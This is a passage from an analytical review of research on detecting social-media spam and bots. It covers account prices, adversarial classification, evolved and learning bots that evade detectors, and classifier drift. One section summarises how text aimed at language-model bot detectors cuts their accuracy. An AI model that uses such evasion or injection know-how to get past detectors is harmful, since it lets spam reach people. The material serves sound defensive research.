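Phone verification adds more to the price of an account in some countries than in others. Averaged across platforms, a verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. High prices in some countries protect a platform only if it matters where an account was registered. A spammer can open a Facebook account with a cheap foreign number and use it anywhere, but WhatsApp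 and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so people can see which country a number comes from. In the 30 days before a national election, verification prices in that country rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook and Instagram.

Platforms can also raise the price of fake accounts by rejecting suspicious phone numbers. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with numbers from one large seller and over 90% with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because many platforms block virtual ones. If a seller charged 8 cents for every attempt, a working account would cost about 38 cents at the lower success rate and 9 cents at the higher one. But sellers can spread the cost of one SIM card across hundreds of platforms,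 which limits the effect of a check by any single platform.

Spammers can buy other people's reactions too. COTSI's *Methodology* cites a NATO-affiliated study from 2022 and 2023, in which €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost about five euro cents, 450 times as much as a view. The number of replies an account receives is therefore harder to fake than its view count, but still inexpensive to fake.

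### Does evasion cost spammers their reach?

Money is only part of the cost. Yang and colleagues also argued that evading some features would cost spammers their audience. Their argument has four steps:

1. Spammers make money by reaching strangers.
2. Reaching strangers leaves traces, such as follows that nobody returns and links between unrelated groups of people.
3. To remove these traces, a spammer has to approach fewer strangers or choose them carefully.
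4. Evasion therefore reduces the spammer's profit, so features that measure these traces are hard to evade.

Features of the follow network reveal little about spammers who don't need to befriend or follow strangers. A hijacker reaches the victim's own followers, who already trust the account. The reply spammers whom Uehara and Murayama studied found strangers under popular posts. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers, describes fake accounts that stir up controversy to "harvest clicks and game the algorithms".

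The same feature can be easy for one spammer to evade and hard for another, depending on how they make money. Yang and colleagues rated tweets per day low in robustness because a spammer can post less. But reply spammers on X earn money from views, and they posted about three times as often as general users. Slowing down to the general users' rate would mean giving up about two-thirds of their posts, and probably much of their income. They could spread the posts over three accounts, but each account would need its own paid badge to earn money.

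The third step, that spammers can hide their traces only by approaching fewer strangers or choosing them carefully, is more convincing. But choosing carefully can be easy, because a spammer can gain followers by following people who habitually follow back. The main drawback is that the spam gets less attention.

Account age does not fit the argument, because it has nothing to do with reaching strangers. Its high grade depends on old accounts being expensive. Yang and colleagues' evidence was a bid of $1,550 for one account with a steady 1,390 followers, or about $1.12 per follower. The buyer was probably paying for the followers, so the bid is weak evidence of what an old account without them would sell for. The Cambridge researchers found small sellers who resell existing accounts.

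### Evading several features at once

Yang and colleagues graded each feature separately, but a spammer has to get past the whole classifier, and evading one feature can make another look more suspicious. Suppose the account in the earlier example, which dilutes 50 link messages with 150 harmless ones, had planned to post five links a day for ten days. Adding the harmless messages either raises its posting rate from five a day to 20 or, if it keeps to five a day, extends the job from ten days to 40.

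Both features have low grades, but evading them together cuts the number of links the account can post each day by three-quarters. The spammer could make up for this by running three more accounts, which would cost 12 cents in total at 2013 prices.

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*, found similar conflicts when they simulated spammers who post fake product reviews. A spammer can raise a product's rating from two stars to four by posting only five-star reviews, but this leaves an unusual spread of ratings. Adding some lower ratings hides the pattern but raises the average more slowly. They identified only nine combinations of signals that were worth evading, and concluded that no spammer could evade too many signals at once. But they also reported that some evasions could defeat every signal, so these conflicts make evasion harder without ruling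 it out.

Evading one feature can also help evade others. For example, posting harmless replies lowers an account's URL ratio and raises its share of replies. Adding up the money and effort needed to evade each feature separately can therefore give a total that is too high or too low.

The risk of flagging legitimate users limits how strict a classifier can be. Lowering the threshold for the following-to-follower ratio from 2 to 1 would raise the spammer's cost from $20 to $40. But an honest newcomer who follows 40 accounts and has four followers would need 36 more followers to pass, instead of 16. Unlike the spammer, who can buy followers in bulk, the newcomer would have to earn them or unfollow people.

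### Classifiers and spammers that respond to each other

A branch of machine learning theory studies these choices as a game. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models an email filter and a spammer who know each other's costs. The spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a message through, and makes them only if the gain exceeds the cost. The model is similar to Yang and colleagues', but it applies to the whole classifier instead of one feature.

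A filter can account for a spammer's changes. For each message, it calculates which spam messages the spammer would have changed into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection with 481 spam emails. A standard filter missed 94 of them, but missed all 481 once simulated spammers could add up to 20 words to each. The filter that accounted for the changes missed 93.

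It also wrongly flagged no legitimate emails, while the standard filter flagged two. Spammers in the simulation rarely sent obvious spam without disguising it, so an undisguised message that looked like spam was more likely to be legitimate. The result is encouraging, but the filter was given an exact model of how the spammers would behave. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, their strategies never settled. Spammers added words typical of legitimate email, the filter stopped counting those words as signs of legitimacy, the spammers dropped them, and the words became useful again.

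Real spammers do not know the classifier's rules, but they can learn about them by trial and error. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that if the features can take any value, a spammer can get within any chosen margin of the cheapest evasion by changing only the feature that lowers the score most per dollar. Suppose the score has to fall by six points, and each point costs $5 to remove by changing feature A or $2 by changing feature B. The spammer changes only B and pays $12, so making A more expensive to fake would not help the classifier.

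This result suggests that adding a robust feature does little good if one that is easy to manipulate can outweigh it. It applies less directly to social networks, where many features have limits. A URL ratio cannot fall below 0, so a spammer who reaches that limit may have to change something else. A random forest is also not linear, and once a feature's value is past every threshold in the trees, moving it further does not change the score.

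Lowd and Meek tested a method for disguising spam by changing its yes/no features, using filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. The method failed to get started in 16% of runs on one type of filter and 28% on the other. In more than half of the remaining runs, it found a disguise that needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and it never needed more than 50% extra. The method required many test messages, with medians from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words. On a social network, if each test used up a 4-cent account, 9,000 tests would cost the spammer $360.

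### When legitimate users pay too

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that only the spammer responds to the classifier, while *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that everyone does. In its example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number is closely linked to success at school. Once parents find out, they can buy books that nobody reads. In the model, people change their features whenever they gain more from a better verdict than they lose by making the change.

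A platform's best response to evasion is often to set a stricter threshold than the true boundary. Suppose that legitimate accounts have at least 100 followers and spam accounts have fewer, that followers cost 2 cents each, and that passing is worth $2 to every account. If the platform sets the threshold at 100, a spam account with 50 followers can buy another 50 for $1 and pass. If the platform sets it at 199, even a spam account with 99 followers must spend $2 on 100 more, so it gains nothing by passing. A legitimate account with 100 followers needs 99 more, which cost $1.98, so it still gains 2 cents.

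In this example the classifier makes no mistakes, but legitimate accounts with fewer than 199 followers have to pay to pass. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) discusses a measure of this cost called social burden, the least effort a qualified person would need to make to be accepted. For a legitimate account with 100 followers, it is $1.98.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal classifier when costs are separable, meaning roughly that each state has its own value and the cost of moving to a better one is the difference between the two values. The method also works when people can choose the least costly of several such ways to change, as spammers can when they buy, exchange or farm followers, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of ways. For general costs, the problem is NP-hard, so no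 efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where removing a malicious link would defeat the purpose of the message. With only a small amount of gaming by spammers, the method beat a standard support vector machine, even when the researchers' estimates of the spammers' costs were inaccurate.

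*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the separable-cost assumption as strong and somewhat unrealistic, and allows people to value the verdict differently. If passing is worth $5 to the spammer in the example but still $2 to everyone else, the platform has to raise the threshold to 349 followers to keep out a spam account with 99. The classifier would then also reject legitimate accounts with 100 to 249 followers, because passing would be too expensive for them.

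## What happens when spammers adapt to the whole classifier

Spammers do not publish their methods, so researchers have had to approximate how a spammer adapts to a classifier. Some studied the spam accounts that existing classifiers missed. Others ran harmless bots on live networks to see which ones the platform would remove, or simulated the adaptation on a computer. Few of these substitutes had to make money, so they could evade detection more easily than a spammer can.

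### The accounts that four classifiers missed

Yang and colleagues retested four earlier classifiers, including those by Stringhini, Benevenuto and their colleagues, on 2,060 spam accounts and 20,000 accounts that had posted no malicious links. The best classifier caught 78% of the spam accounts and the worst caught 61%. The missed accounts looked ordinary, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign of evasion.

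Yang and colleagues retrained each classifier on their own collection with ten-fold cross-validation, a harder test for the features than running old classifiers on new spam. The training data included evasive accounts, but the classifiers still misclassified some of them as ordinary users. Retraining can correct an outdated threshold, but it cannot separate accounts whose features overlap.

Some of the shortfall probably came from the proportion of spam in the training data rather than from evasion. Yang and colleagues showed that this proportion affects the detection rate, using their own 18 features and 2,000 spam accounts. With one legitimate account for each spam account, their classifier caught 94.7% of the spam and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the legitimate accounts. With ten for each, it caught 85.3% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. Stringhini and colleagues had measured their 97% on equal numbers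 of spam and legitimate accounts, whereas the retest used about ten legitimate accounts for each spam account. The design by Benevenuto and colleagues did better in the retest than in its original study, where it caught 70.1%, although the retest used a random forest instead of a support vector machine.

Yang and colleagues used malicious links to label their 2,060 spam accounts and acknowledged that some may have been hijacked. A classifier can miss a hijacked account even if the spammer did nothing to evade detection.

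Yang and colleagues' ten new features raised a random forest's detection rate by 11 percentage points and also cut its false positive rate. If 1% of accounts were spam, precision would rise from about 36% to 68%. The features also raised the detection rates of three other algorithms by 8 to 16 percentage points. But the spammers in the collection had little reason to evade newly designed features, so these gains don't show how well the features would work once spammers knew about them.

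### Researchers' own bots on live networks

In a study from 2011, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, in *The Socialbot Network*, ran 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks. The bots posted status updates and sent friend requests. They first approached 5,053 randomly chosen people, and 976 (19%) accepted. They then approached 3,517 people who had a friend in common with them, and 55% accepted. The rate reached 80% among people who shared many friends with a bot. In total, 3,055 people accepted, or about 30 per bot. (The two stages add up to only 2,897. The researchers watched the first requests for six days, so some people may have accepted later.)

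These results weaken two features that had worked on Renren, the acceptance rate and the clustering coefficient. People who share a friend with a bot are more likely to accept its request and to know one another, so approaching them should raise both. The bots' overall acceptance rate of 36% was still below Renren's limit of 50%, but their second-stage rate was above it.

Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, all after users had reported them as spam. All 20 had female profiles, whose friend requests people accepted more often than those from male profiles. In an earlier trial, 15 accounts did not befriend one another first or post updates, and Facebook blocked 93% of them. That trial was small, but the comparison suggests that Facebook relied heavily on user reports, and that people were less likely to report accounts that looked actively used.

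Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues ran 120 bots on Twitter for 30 days for *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), and Twitter suspended 38 of them. The bots received 4,999 follows from 1,952 users, about 42 per bot, which is within the range of 18 to 112 that spam campaigns achieved in Stringhini and colleagues' data. More than a fifth of the bots passed 100 followers, while 46% of all Twitter users had fewer than 100. Some of the bots' followers may have been other bots in the experiment, since up to 39 of the others followed each bot from the start.

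Most of the suspended bots were among the last 30 or so that Freitas and colleagues created. The researchers suggested that Twitter had become suspicious because so many accounts were opened from the same IP addresses. Bots that wrote some of their tweets with a simple statistical text generator were also more likely to be suspended than those that only reposted other people's tweets, but they got more replies and retweets.

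How many followers a bot gained depended heavily on whom it followed. Bots that followed software developers with no particular connection to one another gained the most, while those that followed a tightly connected group of developers gained the fewest. This supports the view that spammers find it hard to fake a position in the network. But on Facebook, people were more likely to accept a bot's friend request if they had a mutual friend.

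Neither set of bots sent spam, so their survival rates are probably higher than a spammer could expect. People have a reason to report an account that advertises something, and a classifier can also measure its links and repeated text.

A newer test used a language model but has the same weakness. In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) posted automatically on all eight networks they tried (X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn) and saw no action against the posts up to the end of July 2024. Facebook and Instagram had each suspended three of their accounts before a fourth lasted, and the researchers suspected that frequent logins had led to the suspensions.

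Most of the posts contained only the word "test", which looks the same whether a person or a language model writes it. The experiment therefore measured how well platforms detect automated posting, and cannot show whether they would recognise machine-written spam. With only one surviving account per platform, it also provides little evidence of how often such accounts survive.

### Bots that evolve against a detector

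A simulation can go further than a live experiment, because the simulated spammer can keep changing until the detector fails. Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) ran such a simulation in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, against a detector that some of them had built earlier. The detector uses only the order of an account's actions, not the content of its posts. It represents each account as a string of letters, with A for a tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet.

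The detector looks for groups of accounts that share long identical runs of letters. For example, the longest run that AACATA and CCACATC share is ACAT. Accounts controlled by the same software often share much longer runs than people do, because people's habits vary.

The researchers started with simulated accounts that all had the same sequence of 2,000 actions. A genetic algorithm randomly changed these sequences, kept the groups whose overall similarity was closer to that of real people, and repeated this for up to 20,000 generations. The final group's overall similarity was within 3% of the human group's. They then mixed some of the evolved bots with real accounts and ran two detectors on the mixture.

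| Detector | Bots | Bots caught | Real accounts wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action sequences | Original | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Action sequences | Evolved | 21% | 20% | 51% |
| Content of posts | Original | 36% | 30% | 56% |
| Content of posts | Evolved | 36% | 14% | 72% |

The sequence detector missed 79% of the evolved bots. It also flagged real people at nearly the same rate as bots, so it did no better than guessing. The other detector had been weak from the start and did no worse on the evolved bots. Its result is hard to interpret because the simulation evolved only sequences of actions, while the detector was designed to use the content of posts. A third detector, also based on content, was right 49.5% of the time on the evolved bots.

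The evolved bots were still recognisable one at a time, because their actions were close to random. Cresci and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy. In its simplest form, with *p*ᵢ as the share of each of the three actions, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log 3

An account that tweets, replies and retweets equally often has an *H* of 1. One whose posts are 60% tweets, 30% replies and 10% retweets has an *H* of about 0.82. The evolved bots averaged close to 1, and real accounts averaged 0.8.

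Cresci and colleagues proposed adding entropy to the detector, but did not test how many evolved bots that would catch. It would probably work only for a while. The algorithm that evolved the bots selected for similarity within the group but not for entropy, so another round that selected for both could remove the difference in entropy.

The simulation gave the algorithm the exact features the detector measured, which a real spammer would have to work out. Unlike a real spammer, the algorithm also had no spam to deliver. Replying and retweeting at random may fool the detector, but it leaves less room for advertising, and the experiment did not measure that loss.

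### Bots that learn to avoid suspension

In a more realistic test, bots had to influence people and avoid a detector at the same time. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on a small social network built for research. The network had 225 accounts for human participants and 80 bots, which promoted four political or scientific opinions for five days. The bots used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. They received rewards for gaining followers and shifting opinions, and penalties when a random forest detector suspended them.

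The bots learned in a simulated network before the experiment. La Gatta and colleagues then tested several detectors on the bots, first after training the detectors on older public datasets and again after retraining them on data from the experiment.

| Method | F1 before retraining | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, first trained on Twitter accounts from 2020 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Language model (Llama, 70 billion parameters) | 0.48 | 0.75 |
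| Reports from participants | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Before retraining, the detectors classified 39% to 56% of accounts correctly. A random forest trained on a collection from 2011 labelled every account a bot. Its F1 was 0.68, the highest of any detector trained on older data, because about half of the tested accounts were bots. Bots made up 26% of accounts on the whole network, so flagging every account there would have a precision of 26%.

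Retraining raised F1 well above the detectors' earlier scores, but only a little above the 0.68 that comes from flagging everyone. The retrained detectors had also been trained on other bots from the same campaigns, and those bots were not adapted to the new versions.

It is unclear how much of the initial failure was due to adaptation. The detectors were trained on Twitter data and tested on an unfamiliar network, where they might have misclassified even ordinary bots. The experiment had no comparison group of bots that did not adapt, which would have settled the question. La Gatta and colleagues acknowledged that both the unfamiliar data and the adaptive bots may have lowered the scores.

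People caught different bots than the detectors did. Participants' reports, weighted by how reliable each reporter had been, had a precision of 67% and found 51% of the bots. Participants did not improve over the five days, but nobody told them whether their reports were right. Combining their reports with the detectors' scores worked better than using either alone. Platforms already collect user reports, and bots that have learned to evade an automatic detector may not fool people.

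### Rewriting the text and leaving the account alone

A spammer with a language model can change text much more easily than an account's history. Katyal tested how changing the text would affect random forests trained on text features, on account features, or on both. In cross-validation, account features separated bots from humans much better than text features did. For the attacks, he trained the classifiers on 70% of his 2,432 Twitter accounts and changed only the text of the bots in the other 30%.

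In the first attack, a program rewrote the bots' tweets so that they contained about as many links, hashtags and mentions as people's tweets, with fewer capitals and fewer repeated exclamation marks. In the second, Katyal left the tweets unchanged and replaced the bots' text features with values drawn at random from human accounts.

| Attack | AUC, text features | AUC, account features | AUC, both |
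|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.842 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Rewritten tweets | 0.785 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Replaced feature values | 0.466 | 0.981 | 0.978 |

Rewriting the tweets raised the text classifier's chance of ranking a bot and a human in the wrong order from about one in six to more than one in five. After the second attack, the classifier did no better than guessing. With 314 bots and 416 humans in the test, random variation could easily explain why it scored 0.466 rather than 0.5, though Katyal describes that score as well below chance.

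The attacks changed only the text of tweets, and none of the account features depends on that text, so their score had to stay at 0.981. The unchanged score is therefore not a measure of how well account features resist evasion. Testing that would require giving the bots older accounts or more followers, both of which spammers can buy.

The last column is more informative because it shows how the combined classifier performed when the text features became misleading. Its AUC fell by only 0.006 in the worst case, probably because it relied more on account features. These were its 12 most important features, and tweet length ranked 13th.

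Katyal also retrained the account classifier, leaving out one group of features at a time. Removing the five features that measure activity per day of the account's life lowered AUC the most, but only from 0.981 to 0.971. This suggests the classifier does not depend on any one group. However, a faked feature does more damage than a missing one, because the classifier counts it as evidence that the account is legitimate.

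The collection also made account features look stronger than they would be on ordinary users. Of the human accounts, 46% had Twitter's verification badge, compared with 1% of the bots. A typical human account had nearly 10,000 followers and a typical bot had about 175 (averaged on a logarithmic scale). Many of the humans must have been public figures, who are easy to tell from bots by their profiles. The reviewers had also used those profiles to label the accounts, while the text classifier was given only a short biography and one tweet.

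The data date from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter began selling its verification badge, and neither attack used a language model. Katyal wrote that there was no public collection of confirmed language-model bots with manual labels. The fox8 network is probably the closest substitute. Wang and colleagues found that the profile alone did as well on it as the full TRACE-Bot. That fits Katyal's conclusion, but the bots and the human accounts in that test came from different periods.

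### Detectors that are language models

Some newer detectors give an account's profile and tweets to a language model and ask whether the account is a bot. This avoids computing features, but the model then reads text the spammer has written. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested three small open models on 1,000 bots and 1,000 human accounts from a public Twitter collection.

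One model, Mistral, was useless even without an attack because it classified almost every account as human. The other two, Llama and Gemma, were right about 90% of the time. Orenstein and Birman then tried four ways of rewording the bots' tweets to make them look more legitimate, and three ways of adding text meant to influence the model directly.

| | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
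| No attack | 91% | 89% |
| Reworded tweets, by method | 81–89% | 57–64% |
| Text aimed at the model, by method | 42–57% | 46–47% |

The largest loss they report is 48%, relative to the starting accuracy. In absolute terms, the text aimed at the model lowered each detector's average accuracy by a little over 40 percentage points. Half of the accounts were human, and Gemma originally judged 92% of those correctly. If it still did, the human accounts alone would give it 46% accuracy, so it must have missed nearly all the bots.

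A feature-based classifier does not have this weakness. It converts a tweet into numbers, such as its length and link count. A spammer can still change these numbers, but no sentence in the tweet can change how the classifier uses them.

Orenstein and Birman recovered most of the lost accuracy by combining several models and giving them a signal of possible manipulation. The combined system was about 86% accurate under attack, with a false positive rate of about 13%, which they call low. Bots made up half of their test set, so these figures imply a detection rate of about 85%. At the same rates, if 1% of accounts were bots, only about 6% of the accounts the system flagged would be bots.

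The models' accuracy also fell without any attack. When the researchers repeated the attack-free test six months later, Llama's accuracy had dropped from 91% to 85% and Gemma's from 89% to 79%. They suggested that updates to the models might be responsible. Llama's drop was more than half as large as the one caused by the most damaging kind of rewording, so small differences between attacks in this study mean little. All three models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to mislead.

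## Whether accuracy holds on later data and live platforms

A classifier can catch 95% of spam and still leave a lot online. Facebook removed 157 million pieces of spam in the last quarter of 2025. If that was 95% of what spammers posted, about eight million pieces stayed up. Spammers who lose an account can also buy another for a few cents and keep posting.

The scores in papers are probably also too high, because researchers usually test a classifier on examples from the same collection as its training data, while a platform has to classify new data as it arrives.

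### Ten days on Twitter

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Features Based Real-time Detection of Drifted Twitter Spam*, measured how fast a classifier goes out of date. They collected tweets with links on ten consecutive days and labelled them with a link-checking service from the security company Trend Micro, which gave them 100,000 spam and 100,000 legitimate tweets per day. They trained classifiers on 20,000 tweets from Day 1, using 12 features that come with every tweet, such as the author's account age and follower count and the number of digits in the text.

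A random forest and a single decision tree each caught about 90% of the spam in Day 1 tweets held out from training. By Day 9, both caught less than 40%. Both correctly classified more than 90% of legitimate tweets throughout.

The Day 1 score probably overstated how well the classifiers worked. Chen and colleagues split that day's tweets at random, so tweets from the same campaign, or even the same account, could appear in both the training and test halves. Part of the later fall may therefore come from losing that overlap.

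The spam itself did change. The average age of the accounts behind it moved between 530 and 730 days, while the average for legitimate tweets stayed between 710 and 740. To compare whole distributions instead of averages, Chen and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

where *P*(*x*) is the share of one day's tweets with the value *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the share on the next day. The result is 0 if the two days match exactly. Suppose accounts under a year old send half of the spam on one day and 80% on the next. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. For account age, the real figures between neighbouring days were 0.24 to 0.44 for spam and 0.03 to 0.05 for legitimate tweets.

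| Divergence for spam tweets | Day 7 to 8 | Day 8 to 9 | Day 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per tweet | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Digits per tweet | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Followers | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Day 9, when the classifiers did so badly, differed sharply from the days before and after it. That looks more like one large campaign that came and went than like spammers gradually learning to evade a classifier. Chen and colleagues attribute drift to evasion, but ordinary turnover among campaigns would produce the same figures, and ten days of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

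Liu, Zhang and Xiang (2016), in *Statistical Detection of Online Drifting Twitter Spam*, ran a similar test with the same 12 features. They trained on ten legitimate tweets for each spam tweet, which is closer to real conditions, and their classifiers performed much worse from the start. A decision tree trained on Day 1 caught 57% of that day's spam and 40% of the spam on Day 6, while a tree trained on Day 6 caught 65%.

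Liu and colleagues also report that the random forest's AUC fell from 0.77 on Day 1 to 0.55 on Day 10, compared with 0.82 for a forest trained on Day 10. Their formula averages the detection rate and the share of legitimate tweets that the classifier passes, though they write a plus sign where a minus belongs. Unlike the usual AUC, it measures performance at one threshold, not across the whole ranking. A value of 0.55 means that the forest's detection rate was only ten percentage points higher than the share of legitimate tweets it flagged.

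High accuracy can hide poor spam detection when most tweets are legitimate. When Liu and colleagues tested classifiers on 100 legitimate tweets for each spam tweet, a random forest was right nearly 99% of the time, about as often as a program that never flags anything. Their own method, which adds artificial spam examples to the training data, caught about ten percentage points more of the spam than the next best classifier. Its accuracy was about two points lower than the forest's, which implies that only about one in five of the tweets it flagged was spam.

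### What retraining recovers

Training a new classifier every day would deal with drift, but somebody has to label each day's tweets first. Chen and colleagues tried to do it with very little labelling:

1. Train a random forest on old labelled tweets.
2. Run it on new, unlabelled tweets, add those it flags as spam to the training data, and retrain.
3. Find the new tweets on which the trees disagree, with between 40% and 70% of them voting "spam".
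4. Label 100 of these by hand, chosen at random, and retrain again.

The second step cannot do much alone, because an old classifier recognises only spam that resembles old spam. The 100 hand-labelled tweets add examples of unfamiliar spam. On Day 9, this method caught over 90% of the spam, compared with about 40% for the forest without it.

The gain came with more false positives, which the detection rate does not measure. F1 stayed above 0.8 on every test day but one. If the test days were half spam, as the collection was, a detection rate of 90% and an F1 of 0.8 imply a precision of 72% and a false positive rate of 35%. At an F1 of 0.85, the false positive rate would still be 22%. Chen and colleagues report overall accuracy between 70% and 80% in one of their tests, which fits that range. They estimate that 5% of tweets on Twitter are spam, and at that share a false positive rate of 35%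 would reduce precision to about 12%.

The likely cause is that the method adds mostly spam to the training data, on the grounds that legitimate tweets hardly change. As the proportion of spam grows, the forest flags tweets more readily. Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that their method must reduce errors. Their argument assumes that the method moves spam further from legitimate tweets, but retraining only moves the classifier's boundary.

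A platform can also retrain only when the spam changes. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Drifted Twitter Spam Classification Using Multiscale Detection Test on K-L Divergence*, monitored the same kind of divergence, retrained when it indicated a drift, and improved both accuracy and the detection rate. They found that when a drift occurred, the divergence changed in much the same way across features, as it did around Day 9 in the table above.

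A platform needs labels for current spam, however often it retrains its classifier. Blacklists provide these labels late, so a classifier trained on them learns to detect a campaign only after most of the damage is done.

### Spam that changed over years

Over longer periods, the useful features can change too. El-Mawass and Alaboodi (2015), in *Hunting for Spammers*, studied Arabic tweets on trending topics in Saudi Arabia in late 2014. They read about 5,000 tweets from one hashtag, about the national football team's defeat, and judged roughly three-quarters of them to be spam. (Their text gives 76.3% and their table 73.6%.)

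They computed the features from earlier studies for the accounts behind these tweets and kept the 14 that best separated spammers from other users, leaving out near-duplicate features. This removed every follower feature (follower count, number of accounts followed and three ratios built from them), along with account age, total tweets and average message similarity. They kept posting frequency, the share of replies, exact or near-exact repeats, and several measures of mentions and hashtags.

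El-Mawass and Alaboodi attribute this to spammers evading detection by buying followers, following one another and leaving accounts idle until they aged. Their method of collecting accounts may matter as much, because every account had posted under one popular hashtag, and spammers who reach people through a hashtag don't need to follow anybody. Account age also kept some influence, because posting frequency is an account's total tweets divided by its age.

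When El-Mawass and Alaboodi retrained older feature sets on the Arabic data, the features that Benevenuto and colleagues published in 2010 still worked nearly as well as the new set. Those of Stringhini and colleagues and of Wang did clearly worse. After four or five years, features that describe what an account posts remained more useful than features that describe its followers.

One new feature is harder to dilute than a simple count. Spammers who push one hashtag can add others to look more varied, so El-Mawass and Alaboodi computed a diversity index:

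diversity = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ²

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an account's hashtag uses that went to hashtag *i*. Suppose an account uses one hashtag 147 times and 20 others once each. It has used 21 different hashtags, about eight times each on average, which looks harmless. Its diversity index is only 1.29, which corresponds to about one hashtag used 130 times. To raise the index to 2, the spammer would need about 61 other hashtags, used once each, instead of 20.

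El-Mawass and Alaboodi found no link in 79.6% of the spam tweets, so links would have been a poor guide to this spam. Some sellers posted a picture of their product and relied on customers to click through to their profile. The Trend Micro collections that Chen and Liu used contain only tweets with links, so the drift measured on them covers only that kind of spam.

Cresci describes a further change from about 2016, when bots with stolen photos, real followers and mostly neutral posts became common. In a 2017 study by his team, people recognised these newer bots only 24% of the time. Platforms had removed 5% of them, compared with 60% of the older ones. The classifier that Chao Yang and colleagues designed for spammers who adapt also failed on the newer bots.

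Given this removal figure, researchers who used suspensions as labels would have marked 95% of the newer bots as legitimate, and a classifier trained on those labels would have learned to miss them.

### When one question is enough

The bots from the 2017 study became one of the standard public test collections for bot detection. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that a single yes/no question separates the bots from the humans in this collection with 98% accuracy, about two percentage points below the best neural network.

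The team took its human accounts from earlier research on natural disasters, and every one of them had tweeted the word "earthquake". A classifier can therefore do very well on this collection by checking for that word, even though people missed three-quarters of the newer bots. The same classifier would be useless anywhere else.

Hays and colleagues trained small decision trees, with at most four yes/no tests in a row, on 11 public collections of Twitter accounts. For the nine collections where they could find a best published result, the small trees came within ten percentage points of it on eight and within five points on six. To test whether a classifier generalizes, they also trained a random forest on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans correctly identified.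 Guessing gives 0.5.

| Collection | Accuracy of a small tree | Tests in a row | Gap to best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam bots and fake followers, 2017 | 98% | 1 | 2 points | 0.84 |
| Accounts around well-known users, 2020 | 82% | 1 | 5 points | 0.55 |
| Honeypot catches of Lee, Eoff and Caverlee | 91% | 2 | 8 points | 0.57 |
| Malicious-link accounts of Chao Yang and colleagues | 96% | 4 | 3 points | 0.62 |
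| Suspicious retweeters in Italy, 2019 | 71% | 4 | 22 points | 0.53 |

When each of the ten collections was left out of training in turn, the forest scored between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven of them. The three better results, including the 0.84, came from collections that shared accounts or methods with the training data.

When Hays and colleagues trained random forests on one collection and tested them on another, some did worse than guessing. That happens if the first collection has very active bots and quiet humans and the second has the reverse. These forests used only four counts from each profile, but the results were similar with every feature that the two collections had in common.

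In each of the first three rows of the table, the tree seems to have learned how the researchers gathered or labelled the accounts. The tree for the 2020 collection checks only whether the account has Twitter's verification badge. The researchers had started from verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human, while other accounts could be dropped if the human labellers disagreed about them. Discarding disputed accounts makes any collection easier to classify, because those are the hard cases.

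In the honeypot collection, the useful test for spam is the date the account opened. Lee, Eoff and Caverlee caught active spammers over several months from December 2009, and few of those accounts were more than a month old when the collection began. Spam accounts are often new because suspended spammers open replacements, but a rule based on a fixed opening date fails on later data.

The problem is at least as bad for spam accounts as for other bots. Hays and colleagues took seven collections of spam accounts and trained a small decision tree to identify which collection each account came from. It was right 97% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, where guessing would give less than 0.15. The accounts in one collection tweeted in Italian because they had promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome. Those in another, which posted links to pornography, had mostly liked a few tweets, while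 accounts in the other collections had not. A classifier trained on any of these collections learns the habits of a few campaigns. Adding similar collections would cover more campaigns, but Hays and colleagues doubt that it would produce a classifier that recognises unfamiliar ones.

### What data about bots says about spam

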